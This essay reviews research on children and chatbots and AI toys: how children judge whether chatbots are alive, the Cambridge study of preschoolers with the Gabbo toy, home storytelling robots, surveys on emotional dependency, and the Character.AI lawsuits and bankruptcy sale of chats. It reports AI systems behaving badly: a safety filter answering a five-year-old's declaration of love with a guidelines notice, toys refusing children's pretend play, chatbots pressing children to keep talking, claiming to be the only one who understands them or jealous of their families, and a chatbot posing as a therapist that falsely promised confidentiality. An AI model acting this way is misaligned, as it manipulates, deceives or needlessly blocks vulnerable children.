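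In Langer and colleagues' study, 95% of the six- to ten-year-olds said the SmartBot was not alive. They had just watched an experimenter type a request and seen the machine produce a story, which may have made it unusually clear that the SmartBot was artificial. Even so, they disagreed about whether it had feelings, made decisions or thought for itself.

### Knowing that it is a program

Jayathilake and Ma found eight studies in which children described a chatbot as a machine while treating it like a person. They call this dual consciousness. A child might say "it's programmed by humans" and then ask the chatbot what its favourite colour is or whether it feels happy. Some children described a chatbot as made by people but able to think for itself. Others contrasted it with Google or a calculator, or predicted that it would begin an answer with "As an AI language model".

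Jayathilake and Ma think these children suspend disbelief, as people do at the theatre. They go along with the illusion while remembering how it works, so they are not confused about reality. Clark and Fischer give a similar account, in which people keep track of a machine and a character at the same time. If this is right, the child who asks about favourite colours is in much the same position as a child with an invisible friend.

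The examples do not all fit this interpretation. The question about the colour might be play, small talk or an attempt to find out what the chatbot will say. A child who describes a chatbot as programmed but able to think for itself seems to be stating a belief about what it is, not suspending disbelief. Adults hear a contradiction because they assume that a program only does what its instructions make it do, but most of the children in Flanagan and colleagues' study thought that Alexa could choose to depart from its programming. A child who thinks this can call a chatbot both a program and a friend without contradiction, just as she could call someone both a nurse and a friend.

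A child who knows that a chatbot is a program can still misunderstand it unless she also thinks that programs don't have feelings. If a child says "it's just a computer", the interviewer should ask her whether computers can be lonely.

Children's explanations of breakdowns are similarly hard to interpret. Across the 35 studies, some children said a silent chatbot was hungry, tired, scared or even dead. Others said it wasn't listening, or tried again in simpler words. A child who says a talking tree has died could be alarmed, joking or describing a flat battery, as adults do when they say a phone has died.

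### What the review can say about age

Jayathilake and Ma draw strong conclusions about age from thin evidence. They regard dual consciousness as the most protective of the outcomes they found, and say that it is largely absent in the youngest children, who are also the most inclined to see machines as alive. They also say that romantic attachment to chatbots and deliberate abuse of them appear only in adolescence. If correct, these conclusions would matter a great deal to anyone designing a product for children.

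The problem is how the review assigns findings to ages. Jayathilake and Ma matched the age range of each study's participants to one or more of Piaget's stages of general thinking (roughly two to seven, seven to eleven, and twelve and over). For each outcome, they then noted which stages were covered by the studies that reported it. This method doesn't show which children in a study said what. One study covered children from two to eight, and the review counts it in the youngest stage even if the relevant remark came from an eight-year-old.

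The evidence for dual consciousness looks different with the ages from the original studies beside it.

| What children did | Stages the review assigns | Ages in the studies it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Compared a chatbot with other technology | All three | 2–8, 7–13, 13–17 |
| Called it human-made but autonomous | Youngest and middle | 4–7, 7–12 |
| Contrasted its workings with human creativity | Middle only | 6–11, 8–12 |
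| Recognised its disclaimers | Middle and oldest | 7–13, 9–14 |

Half of the rows include the youngest stage, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that dual consciousness is largely absent at that stage. The review's case depends mainly on the last row, because the review treats recognising a chatbot's limits as the most protective kind of awareness. But a child can recognise a disclaimer such as "As an AI language model" only if the chatbot gives one. The studies of younger children mostly used storytelling or reading partners and characters such as the talking tree, which may never have given such a disclaimer.

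The review also includes very little evidence about children under six. By its own count, only a fifth of the studies included the youngest stage, and most of those also included children as old as seven or eight. Only one study, in which three- to five-year-olds talked with the tree, was limited to children under six. If researchers have hardly looked for an ability in four-year-olds, the lack of reports is weak evidence that they don't have it.

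The claims about romance and deliberate abuse both rest on one study, which combined interviews with Reddit posts. Its participants were all 13 to 17 years old, so it could not have found either outcome at any other age. Most of the chatbots in the other studies were educational, and a ten-year-old is unlikely to fall in love with an educational chatbot. The review therefore doesn't show that romantic attachment is more common among adolescents, though it probably is.

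According to the review, emotional dependency starts in middle childhood. As evidence, the review cites the same three studies that it cites elsewhere for intimate disclosure, such as telling a chatbot about family conflicts. Confiding in a chatbot may lead to dependency, but sharing one secret does not by itself make a child dependent.

Most of the studies also could not have detected dependency, because they observed children in a single session or a few short ones. Two exceptions lasted two weeks and five weeks. Jayathilake and Ma acknowledge that the sessions were short, that few young children took part and that their own age categories were rough, but their conclusions often read as if these problems were minor.

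Differences between chatbots also make the studies hard to compare. Of the 35 studies, 28 used OpenAI's models, but with very different characters and instructions. A chatbot's manner can change what young people think of it. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents attributed more human qualities to a chatbot with a relational style than to one that was open about being a machine. Different results from a study of six-year-olds and a study of twelve-year-olds may therefore reflect differences between the chatbots rather than between the children.

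### Invisible friends and chatbots at age four

Still, the review raises the question of why children who know that their invisible friends are unreal would lack the same awareness about chatbots. Four-year-olds can say that they made up their invisible friends, and in the Oregon interviews 83 of 86 children showed no confusion about whether such a friend was real.

Understanding a chatbot may take different knowledge from understanding an invisible friend. To know that an invisible friend is pretend, a child only has to remember inventing it. She has no such memory of a chatbot's replies, so somebody has to teach her where they come from. Until then she has to judge from what she can observe. Xu and colleagues found that children who cannot see their conversation partner judge by language and tone, which are what a language model with a good synthetic voice imitates best.

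But the contrast may also come from the questions. The Oregon researchers asked children about pretend friends and listened for remarks such as "I made it up". Researchers who study chatbots more often ask whether a chatbot can think, hear or feel sad, and count the answers. A five-year-old might easily say yes to all of these about her invisible friend, and no psychologist would conclude that she believed the friend was real. If the same answers about Fluffo look like confusion, it is partly because nobody asked the children whether they were pretending.

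There is probably a real difference. The children in Severson's dissertation said they were pretending about a stuffed animal but not about Pleo, which couldn't even talk. But these children were seven or older, and Pleo is a robot. The size of the difference is unknown for four-year-olds and chatbots, and the review's finding that children that age lack protective awareness should not count for much either way.

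A fairly simple study could narrow the gap by asking children the same questions about an imaginary companion, a talking toy and a rock. Researchers would recruit four- and five-year-olds who already have an imaginary companion and give them the toy for a few weeks. They would then ask, "Did you make up what it says?" and "If you forgot about it, would it be sad? Really sad, or just pretend sad?" Children who understand that their companion's feelings are pretend, but don't understand this about the toy, should answer "just pretend" about the companion and "really" about the toy. If they answer "just pretend" about both, their apparent lack of awareness in earlier research was largely due to how the questions were asked.

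Some of the children could also invent the toy's name, history and personality before it first speaks. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) points out that researchers know less about how children treat conversational AI when the children help decide who it is and meet it through a familiar toy. If creative control over an invisible friend keeps children aware that it is pretend, these children should be quicker than the others to say that the toy's sadness is pretend too.

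## Observations of young children playing with AI toys

In most of the chatbot experiments, children had a task, usually making up a story with a partner the researchers had introduced. Ordinary play is less structured. A three-year-old changes the subject, talks over people, and puts a toy to bed and expects it to stay there. Until 2026, researchers had hardly looked at how AI toys perform during such play, though companies sold an estimated 22 million of the toys in 2025 alone. *A scoping review of children’s play with GenAI toys* searched four databases for studies of AI toys for children aged five and under, and only seven of the 346 results qualified. According to Spichak, in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, all seven came out between 2019 and 2022, before large language models were common in consumer products.

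### Fourteen children and Gabbo

In March 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, developmental psychologists at the University of Cambridge, published a study that closely observed young children playing with an AI toy. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how they video-recorded 14 children, aged three to five, meeting an AI toy for the first time at London children's centres. The toy was Gabbo, made by Curio, which Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, likens to a blue Game Boy with legs. The project focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage. The researchers interviewed each child and a parent afterwards, using a drawing activity to help conversation. They also surveyed early-years practitioners and ran focus groups and workshops with practitioners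 and 19 leaders of children's charities.

*New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), published by CHIA, a Cambridge research centre that Gibson co-directs, calls this the first systematic study of how such toys influence development in children under five. "Influence" is too strong, because a first play session can't show an effect on development. The recordings are much better evidence of where the play broke down.

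### Three replies that went wrong

A three-year-old offered Gabbo, a plush toy, an imaginary present. Gabbo replied, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. The reply was literally true, but a pretend present invites the other player to guess what is inside, or to unwrap it and be delighted. Even the refusal could have kept the game going if Gabbo had given the child a chance to offer help instead of changing the subject.

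Another three-year-old said, "I'm sad." Gabbo answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going," and asked what to talk about next. According to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), the toy had misheard him as saying "you're sad", so its reply was fairly reasonable given what it had heard. An adult who misheard him might still have seen from his face that he was sad. Goodacre and Gibson note that the reply may have signalled to the boy that his sadness was unimportant.

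When a five-year-old girl said she loved the toy, Gabbo gave her a "friendly reminder" to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided" and asked how she would like to proceed. The toy had presumably heard her correctly. Restin attributes the reply to a child-safety filter on the OpenAI model behind the toy. Gibson told Dezeen that it was perhaps "overcompensation" by a safeguard, though she does not think the toy should say it loves the child back. A five-year-old would not know what the guidelines are and could easily conclude that she had done something wrong.

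This girl seems to have liked Gabbo anyway. Restin reports that she drew it dancing and got it to join an imaginary spaceship race. Gabbo suggested counting down from three, she continued with "Two, one," and it finished with "Blast off!"

No single change would have fixed all three replies. Better speech recognition might have helped the sad boy, but it would not have helped the girl, whose problem was the filter, or the child with the present. Children also could not interrupt the toy while it was talking, it cut in when they paused for a second, and it sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. Several children became visibly frustrated.

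### Whose story it is

A stuffed bear never contradicts a child's story, so it is asleep whenever she says it is. Restin reports that when a three-year-old tried to put Gabbo to bed, it told her that it never got tired and was always ready for more fun. A talking toy can contradict the child's story like this, change the subject, or take over the story. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) says that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", a rule that AI toys often break.

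The rule is a little too strict, since the spaceship race improved when Gabbo suggested a countdown. Other children also add ideas, and they constantly refuse things. The important question is whether the child can use the response.

Imaginary companions refuse things too, but the child invents the refusal and can use it to continue the game. If her invisible friend will not go to bed, she can decide that he is afraid of the dark and leave a light on. When Gabbo refused, the child lost some creative control and got very little in return, because the refusal came from a fact about machines and not from the story. A three-year-old can't do much with the information that her patient, baby or guest does not sleep.

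The toy that could not open a present also called itself a happy little bot. If it were always literal, a child could learn that it doesn't pretend. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) saw the same mixture in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, when they watched eight children aged 6 to 11 with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok. Grok told the children that its birthday was on August 28 and proposed a "mini rocket party". But when children suggested putting a toy in timeout, it answered that it was there to chat and have fun. The toys kept up the company's make-believe but turned down some of the children's. A child hears the make-believe and the refusals in the same voice, which can't make it easier for her to tell which of the toy's claims are part of a game.

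Having the machine start the game may not solve this. *Serious Play to Encourage Socialization between Unfamiliar Children* (2025) describes Robert Robot, a talking LEGO robot that introduced itself to pairs of preschoolers, said it loved bricks and gave them imaginative tasks. The children mostly ignored the pretence, though the older ones ignored it somewhat less. The researchers could not tell whether the problem was their design, their observation or social robots generally.

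The harm from interrupting a child's pretend play is less certain than the critics of AI toys in the Cambridge report might assume. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies that linked pretend play to social competence, but also cites work by Lillard and colleagues, who doubted that the evidence shows pretend play causing broad developmental benefits. A toy that interrupts pretending might therefore do little lasting harm, though it would still be a bad toy because it stops a child from playing when she wants to.

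### Older children and the off switch

The children in Dangol and colleagues' study had more trouble getting the toys to stop than getting them to pretend. The toys went quiet when told "go to sleep". One boy said "Go to bed" and then asked his toy to do so for "like two seconds", but it kept offering him activities. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". He and his partner also tried "Stop. You're arrested," which a human playmate would probably have recognised as part of a game. In another group, a toy kept directing two boys to its companion app, which they called advertising.

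The children then began insulting the toys, calling them ugly and dumb. They joked about throwing one in the ocean, and drew one in water as a punishment for not listening. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. Dangol and colleagues argue that the lack of consequences encouraged the children to go further. That is plausible, but the toys were also malfunctioning in front of other children, who may have found the insults funny. Not every exchange was hostile. When a toy denied being evil, a boy asked whether an evil person would say the same, and the toy replied, "You got me there."

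Some children were put off by how clever the toys were. "It's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12," one boy said. GeekWire's *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI stuffed toys* reports that another child in the study, asked whether they would like a bedtime story from an AI toy, answered, "I think it's gonna destroy my dreams as a tiny kid."

### Hugs, kisses and hide-and-seek

The younger children in London were more affectionate. They hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Most of the parents and educators thought such toys could help children communicate, but many also worried that children would form one-sided attachments to them. One practitioner described a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't". Goodacre cautioned that the children's reactions might just reflect vivid imaginations, but also saw potential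 for an unhealthy relationship.

Her caution is right, and earlier research supports it. Preschoolers showed the robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog about the same amount of affection, so a hug is weak evidence of what a child thinks she is hugging. Hide-and-seek is not much better, because a child can play it with a bear by doing the bear's hiding as well as her own. If she closed her eyes, counted to ten and expected Gabbo to have moved, that would be much better evidence that she had misunderstood it. In Washington, a girl of six or older hugged a toy after it said its favourite number was seven. She was later disappointed that it had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to the children at any time. Wanting the toy to call her is better evidence of what she thought it was than the hug, though she might have said the same of a cartoon character.

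Goodacre also worries that children will tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and get comfort from neither. The case of the sad three-year-old shows how a toy could fail to comfort a child. But an observation with a parent nearby cannot show whether children who have such a toy at home confide less in their parents.

### What parents and practitioners hope for

Adults named language most often as a benefit. Some parents in the Cambridge study were enthusiastic about the toy's potential for learning, and one said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that the practitioners in its survey, focus groups and workshop could see a role for the toys in language and communication but thought a social role, such as friend, inappropriate. They also feared that any benefits would reach only families who could afford the toys. In the survey,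 69% said their sector needed more guidance, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children.

Oh and colleagues interviewed ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15. The parents hoped that AI could open role play to children who find it hard to join in, and help parents take part, but they feared that it would weaken children's imagination or that children would become attached to it. The hopes and fears came from the same features, such as the ability to play a character and respond to the child. The parents were responding to a description and two storyboards, so their answers are about what such a product might do.

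### What a first meeting can show

A single recording proves that a toy on sale can answer a declaration of love with a notice about guidelines, but it cannot show how often this happens. A study of 14 children can also miss serious problems. If a fault affected one child in ten, almost a quarter of studies that size would include no affected child.

First meetings are also unusual because the toy is new and the child has not yet learned how to talk to it. Over time, her frustration might fade as she adapts, her attachment might grow, or she might get bored and put the toy away. The toy's memory can have little effect in a first meeting because it has nothing to remember yet. Dangol and colleagues held two sessions, but they too say that their study does not capture how play changes with familiarity, and that children might behave differently at home without researchers around.

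### Eight days at home, two weeks at school

In *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026), ten children aged four to six had a storytelling robot at home for eight days. A language model wrote the stories and the robot's side of the conversation, working in four words that the parents wanted their child to learn. On average, the children used the robot on six of the eight days and heard 14 stories. Parents recorded who started 77 of the sessions, and the child started 16 of these. Adults or a routine started most of the rest, so these children were not constantly asking for the robot, although a limit of four stories a day would have made overuse hard to spot. One child listened to nearly every story available but rated them only "okay", so heavy use does not necessarily mean enjoyment.

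Eight of the nine children who answered said that they liked or loved ELLA. The exception was a four-year-old with a speech delay, who said, "she doesn't want to talk to me." According to the logs, ELLA had once failed to recognise his request for another story. On the last day, it told only a goodbye story, as scheduled. He took the error and the planned ending as a lack of interest in him. This is only one child, but his remark is hard to read as pretence, because a child who invents a friend for fun has little reason to make her reject him and then dislike her for it. Speech recognition errors are probably most common for children like him, whose speech is harder to understand.

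The robot missed children's invitations, as Gabbo had. After a story about a pink axolotl, a four-year-old told it to hold on and not go to sleep while she fetched her own toy axolotl. It kept asking about the word "gumption", and when she came back and held up the toy, it talked over her with a definition. Another child wanted to make clothes for the robot, and another looked inside and reported that "it has a computer inside".

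The study gives some support to the hope that these toys help children learn language. On average, the children knew 2.6 more of their four words at the end than at the start. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the robot did better than a parent reading stories containing the same words. Some parents also practised the words with their children between sessions.

*If My Toy Could Talk* reports a longer study, but one held at school, in which 76 children aged seven to nine spent two weeks designing talking versions of their own toys. They chose each toy's purpose, personality, rules and voice, then talked with them on a screen. Most made their toys kind and supportive, although there is evidence that children invent unruly companions. The way the children were questioned may explain this apparent conflict. A child answering "What is your toy's job or special purpose?"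 in front of a teacher is likely to give a respectable answer, and the question doesn't suit an unruly companion, such as one who puts yogurt in people's hair, because it has no obvious job.

When a toy didn't behave as designed, the children usually corrected it, kept trying or tested it again. Few went back to change the settings, even though they could at any time. They may have seen the toy as somebody to argue with, or arguing may just have been quicker. Teachers could also make the toys give wrong facts, so catching mistakes was part of the lesson.

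*The robot that stayed* covers a much longer period. Twenty families with a child aged three to six kept a reading robot for several months in 2021, and researchers returned in 2025, when the children were seven to ten. The researchers had wondered whether a robot that helped a four-year-old would seem babyish to an eight-year-old. That robot predates the current toys. A company can update how these newer toys talk as a child grows, so the child may have less reason to outgrow them.

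## Surveys and case reports on emotional dependency

A child is emotionally dependent on a chatbot only if she relies on it for comfort or company, finds it hard to stop using it, and gives up time with other people or other activities for it. A child who keeps using a chatbot for years may just like it.

Frequent use, enjoyment and attachment can all occur without dependency, so counting hours of use can flag children who aren't dependent and miss some who are. A boy may enjoy role-playing with a chatbot for two hours a day all winter, then forget about it when the football season starts. A girl who names her chatbot and wishes it good night is attached to it, as many children are to a stuffed bear. But a teenager who uses one for only twenty minutes each evening may be dependent if she can't settle without it and no longer rings the friend she used to talk to.

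### How researchers measure dependency

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) includes a simple measure of dependency. The organisation, which advises American families on media and technology, commissioned a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. The 1,032 who used AI answered questions about it, and the researchers counted three replies as signs of dependency:

1. Going without AI for a month would be very or somewhat hard (20% of users).
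2. It is difficult to start or finish homework without AI (16% of those who used it for homework).
3. AI sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do (11% of users).

In all, 29% of users gave at least one of these replies and 4% gave all three. Among daily users, 52% gave at least one.

These figures probably overstate emotional dependency, because only the last reply concerns feelings. The survey's definition of AI also included search summaries and image generators, so a child who would miss having fractions explained counts as showing a sign of dependency. No question covered whether children had given up friends or activities. Even the reply about being understood is hard to interpret, since a child who gives it may simply have unsympathetic classmates.

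Researchers would measure emotional dependency better if they asked what a child does when she is upset, how she feels when the chatbot is unavailable, and what she has stopped doing since she began using it. Common Sense Media asked something close to the second question in its earlier research on phones, in which 18% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they often felt restless, frustrated or irritated when they couldn't get online or check their phone. Researchers could ask the same about a chatbot, and ask a parent too, since a child may not notice that she sees less of her friends.

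### Depending on something you know is a program

In focus groups for *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report by the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, a 14-year-old boy said he liked being able to socialise with a chatbot when his friends were offline or out. He didn't mind that it wasn't a real person, because "not everything has to be exactly real".

His remark suggests how a child could come to depend on a chatbot without being mistaken about what it is. Suppose he feels lonely, opens the app, gets a friendly reply within seconds and feels better. The next time he is lonely, he opens it sooner. Ringing a friend takes more nerve and might go badly, so he does it less often, and it gets harder with less practice. He never has to believe that the chatbot has feelings. Some gamblers likewise can't stop playing a slot machine, even though they know it is only a machine.

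If this account is right, teaching children that chatbots are programs will correct a belief but may not change a habit. Beliefs may still matter, because a child who thinks the chatbot misses her would feel that staying away was unkind.

### How many children use chatbots for company or advice

Several surveys show how common such use is. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. EU Kids Online (2026), a network of academic researchers, surveyed children in 17 European countries. Internet Matters surveyed British children as well as holding its focus groups. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of American teenagers for Common Sense Media.

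| Survey | Children and date | Company or friendship | Feelings, worries or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues, Australia | 1,950 aged 10–17, February–March 2026 | 17% of users had hung out or chatted with AI, "a bit like a friend" | 22% of users had chatted about feelings or challenges |
| EU Kids Online, 17 countries | 25,592 aged 9–16, 2025 | Not on the list of activities | 15% of all children had talked to AI about worries in the past month |
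| Internet Matters, UK | 1,000 aged 9–17, April–May 2025 | 6% of users had wanted a friend | 23% of users had sought advice |
| Robb and Mann, US | 1,060 aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | 9% of all teenagers used AI as a friend or best friend | 12% of all teenagers used it for emotional or mental health support |
| Common Sense Media, US | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Not on the list of uses | 37% of users had discussed feelings or personal problems |

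Robb and Mann found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, while Herbert and colleagues found that only 8% of Australian children had. Most of the gap probably comes from how each survey defined a companion. The Australian researchers counted only products marketed as companions, such as Character.AI and Replika. Robb and Mann told teenagers that companions were for things like chatting about their day, and that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion counted too.

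The Australian survey supports the broader definition in one respect, because half of the children who had used an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT had used it for something personal. Assistant users were more likely than companion users to have sought personal advice (46% against 28%), but less likely to have chatted socially, role-played or flirted (28% against 43%). The companion group had only 77 children, so these differences are approximate.

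Some surveys report percentages of all children, while others report percentages of users. In the 2026 survey, about 17% of the Australian children and 32% of the American children, including non-users, had ever talked to AI about their feelings or problems. The European figure of 15% covers a single month, and it hides large differences between countries, from 3% in Ireland to 24% in Italy.

The wording of a question affects the percentages as much as the choice of which children to count. When British children picked their reasons for using chatbots from a list, 6% chose wanting a friend, as did 5% of Australian users. But when Internet Matters asked whether talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend, 35% of users agreed. Agreeing that a conversation feels friendly is much easier than saying that you went looking for a friend. Similarly, 12% of British users agreed that they used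 chatbots because they had nobody else to speak to, while 6% of Australian users picked a similar reason from a list.

It is probably the case that about one user in twenty goes to a chatbot for friendship and several times as many discuss feelings or worries with one. These figures depend on what children will admit. The Australian families came from an online panel, and children joined through a parent, which may have made some children reluctant to mention an AI companion. Fewer than half of the parents whose child had used one knew about it.

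None of the surveys included a child under nine, so they provide no data on five-year-olds with talking toys. Preteens as well as teenagers use AI for companionship. In Australia, 21% of users aged 10 to 12 had hung out or chatted with AI about their interests, compared with 15% of older users. Older teenagers more often wanted advice.

### Friends still come first for most

Robb and Mann's survey found that 80% of teenagers who had used AI companions spent more time with friends than with the AI. Another 13% spent about equal time with each, and 6% spent more time with the AI, including 1% who spent much more. These results give little support to Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, who spoke of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines" in the organisation's announcement of the survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

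This is good evidence against mass replacement, but it doesn't rule out dependency. Teenagers see friends at school whether or not they confide in them, so a boy could spend six hours a day among friends and still take every serious worry to a chatbot. A third of the users had at some point chosen AI over a real person for something important or serious. Half of these had done so only once or twice, and 4% of all users said they did it frequently.

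Robb and Mann also report that 67% of teenagers said conversations with AI were less satisfying than those with friends. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes teenagers who had never used an AI companion and were presumably guessing.

The best evidence about displacement comes from the 2026 American survey, in which children said whom they would choose to talk to first about their feelings or personal problems. Overall, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. The chatbot's share rose to 14% among children who often felt lonely, and to 16% among those who rated their happiness at six or below out of ten. Even in these groups, most children preferred a person, but a child who would rather talk to her mother may still talk to a chatbot when her mother is asleep.

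Internet Matters classed British children as vulnerable if they received special educational support or needed professional help for a physical or mental health condition. Among the 133 vulnerable chatbot users, 16% had wanted a friend and 23% said they had nobody else to speak to, compared with 4% and 9% of other users. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used an AI companion, compared with 7% of children with no disability or diagnosis. An average across all children can look reassuring even when a minority relies on chatbots much more heavily.

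### Does loneliness lead to chatbots, or chatbots to loneliness?

In the 2026 American survey, 54% of children who used AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used it less often or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower than children who never used AI, at 7.9 out of ten compared with 8.5.

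Lonely children may seek out chatbots. Some of the teenagers whom EU Kids Online interviewed described turning to chatbots when they were lonely, worried or vulnerable. Chatbots may also deepen loneliness, because they take up time and friends may seem slow and difficult by comparison. Both could happen to the same child, who might use chatbots more when lonely and become lonelier as a result.

Other factors could also explain the link between daily AI use and loneliness. Sixteen-year-olds are far more likely than ten-year-olds to use AI daily, and if they are also lonelier, their age could explain part of the link. A child who moves to a new school might become lonely and also turn to AI for more help with homework. Because the American survey measured use of any kind of AI, some of its daily users may never have told a chatbot how they felt. Common Sense Media's researchers warn that a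 single survey cannot separate these explanations.

Of the Australian children who had discussed personal things with ChatGPT, only 9% said they did so from their first use, while 35% said they started after using the app lots of times. If all of them had been looking for a confidant, more should have started at once. This is weak evidence that some children come for help with homework and gradually start talking about themselves. However, the children were relying on memory, and they may have been slow to confide because they were cautious.

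Following the same children for a year or two would give better evidence about whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or results from it. Researchers could check whether children who are lonely at the start later use chatbots more than others, and whether heavy users become lonelier than other children who began equally lonely. In 2025 Internet Matters described the evidence on long-term effects as limited, and in 2026 Herbert and colleagues still listed those effects as a subject for future research.

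The best-known trial involved adults. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, by text or voice and in different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and to socialise less with other people. But the researchers had not assigned how much each person used it, so this finding, like a survey's, cannot show whether heavier use caused these differences. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so it could not show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

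A trial with children could instead test the effect of stopping. Researchers would recruit teenagers who talk to a chatbot most days and help a randomly chosen half stop for a month. If those teenagers became less lonely than the rest, the chatbot had probably been making their loneliness worse. If they became lonelier, they had been getting some real company from it, though a month may be too short for old friendships to recover.

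### The Character.AI cases

The most serious harms that families have attributed to dependency involve Character.AI, a service where users talk with chatbot characters and can create their own. In mid-2025, according to Robb and Mann, the company was marketing it to children as young as 13.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) links his death to a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a chatbot character. His mother sued the company behind the chatbot, alleging that it had abused her son and encouraged him to end his life. Other families also sued over self-harm and suicide among teenagers. The company settled several of the cases in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm in those cases.

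Other accounts are more indirect. Internet Matters reports that a British MP told Parliament about a constituent who alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had groomed her 12-year-old son. Robb and Mann mention a 17-year-old who became isolated and had violent outbursts after using AI companions.

Conversation logs make these cases more informative than many other reports of harm. If a child told a chatbot that he wanted to die, the log can show exactly how the chatbot replied. One log is enough to prove that a product can respond dangerously, and the company should fix the problem without waiting for a survey. The log may also show whether the child or the chatbot raised an idea first.

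The logs cannot show how the child would have fared without the chatbot. A teenager in despair may talk to it more because he is getting worse, and the conversations may then make him worse still. Medical records, messages to friends and accounts from school could help establish how he was before he started, but they would seldom settle whether the chatbot made him worse. A handful of lawsuits also cannot show how common such harm is, because families whose child got bored with the app, or found it helpful, have no reason to sue.

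Broader checks suggest that poor responses to distress were not limited to a few conversations. Herbert and colleagues report that the Australian regulator questioned the companies behind four popular AI companions. Three of the four did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in what a user wrote. Among American children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said that a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. Many of the others may not have needed that support, so the remaining share is not a failure rate.

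In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A rule like this works only if the company knows a user's age. In an Internet Matters focus group earlier that year, a 14-year-old boy said that he had replaced his Character.AI account with one that gave a false age, probably his mother's.

### The bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

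Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale, including users' conversations. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale involved more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to users registered as minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale, objecting that the proposed terms did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit what it could do with the information.

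The opening bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the backer's identity confidential, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay a further $20 million for certain assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service running, with adult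 users' characters and chat histories intact. Both deals need court approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

Character.AI says that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, will go to Smirks and Pangs. This answers much of the attorneys general's objection, but perhaps not all of it. They had also asked the court to protect chats that people wrote as minors, and someone who joined at 15 may now be 18. The 14-year-old with the false age would also count as an adult.

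Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist when consumer groups tested it and told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But the company's terms in June 2025 gave it a permanent, transferable licence to use and commercialise what users wrote. A child is likely to tell a chatbot more if she depends on it than if she merely likes it, so more of her private information could be sold if the company fails.

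### Are imaginary companions grounds for reassurance?

This evidence can be read optimistically. Children have always befriended characters that aren't real, most of them have other friends too, and the characters usually fade without doing harm, apparently even among high-risk adolescents. Adults who saw such companions as a sign of trouble were mostly wrong, and adults may now be making the same mistake about chatbots.

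Part of this applies well to chatbots. Children ordinarily talk to characters, enjoy them and grow fond of them, and the friendship figures suggest that most teenagers put their friends before chatbots. Many children also lose interest. Of the Australian children, 8% had tried an AI companion, but only 4% had used one in the previous four weeks. Some of the others may still have been occasional users, but researchers would expect more recent use if most children who tried a companion became dependent on it.

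The argument is much weaker on how the relationship ends. An imaginary companion disappears when the child stops imagining it, but a chatbot can contact her after she stops using it. When Internet Matters' researchers posed as teenagers and discussed restrictive eating with a Character.AI chatbot, it messaged them unprompted the next day to ask how they were feeling. One such message could be kind. But 8% of Australian users said that a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop. Some also said that a chatbot had claimed to be the only one who understood them (5%), suggested they wouldn't be okay without it (4%) or said it was jealous of their friends or family (3%).

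Children do invent bossy and possessive friends, so these lines alone don't distinguish a chatbot from an imaginary companion. But with a chatbot, a company may profit from a child's reluctance to log off. It can produce clingy characters without any employee deciding to, by favouring whatever keeps users talking. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that devoted users don't guarantee a profit, but companies still have an incentive to keep them talking.

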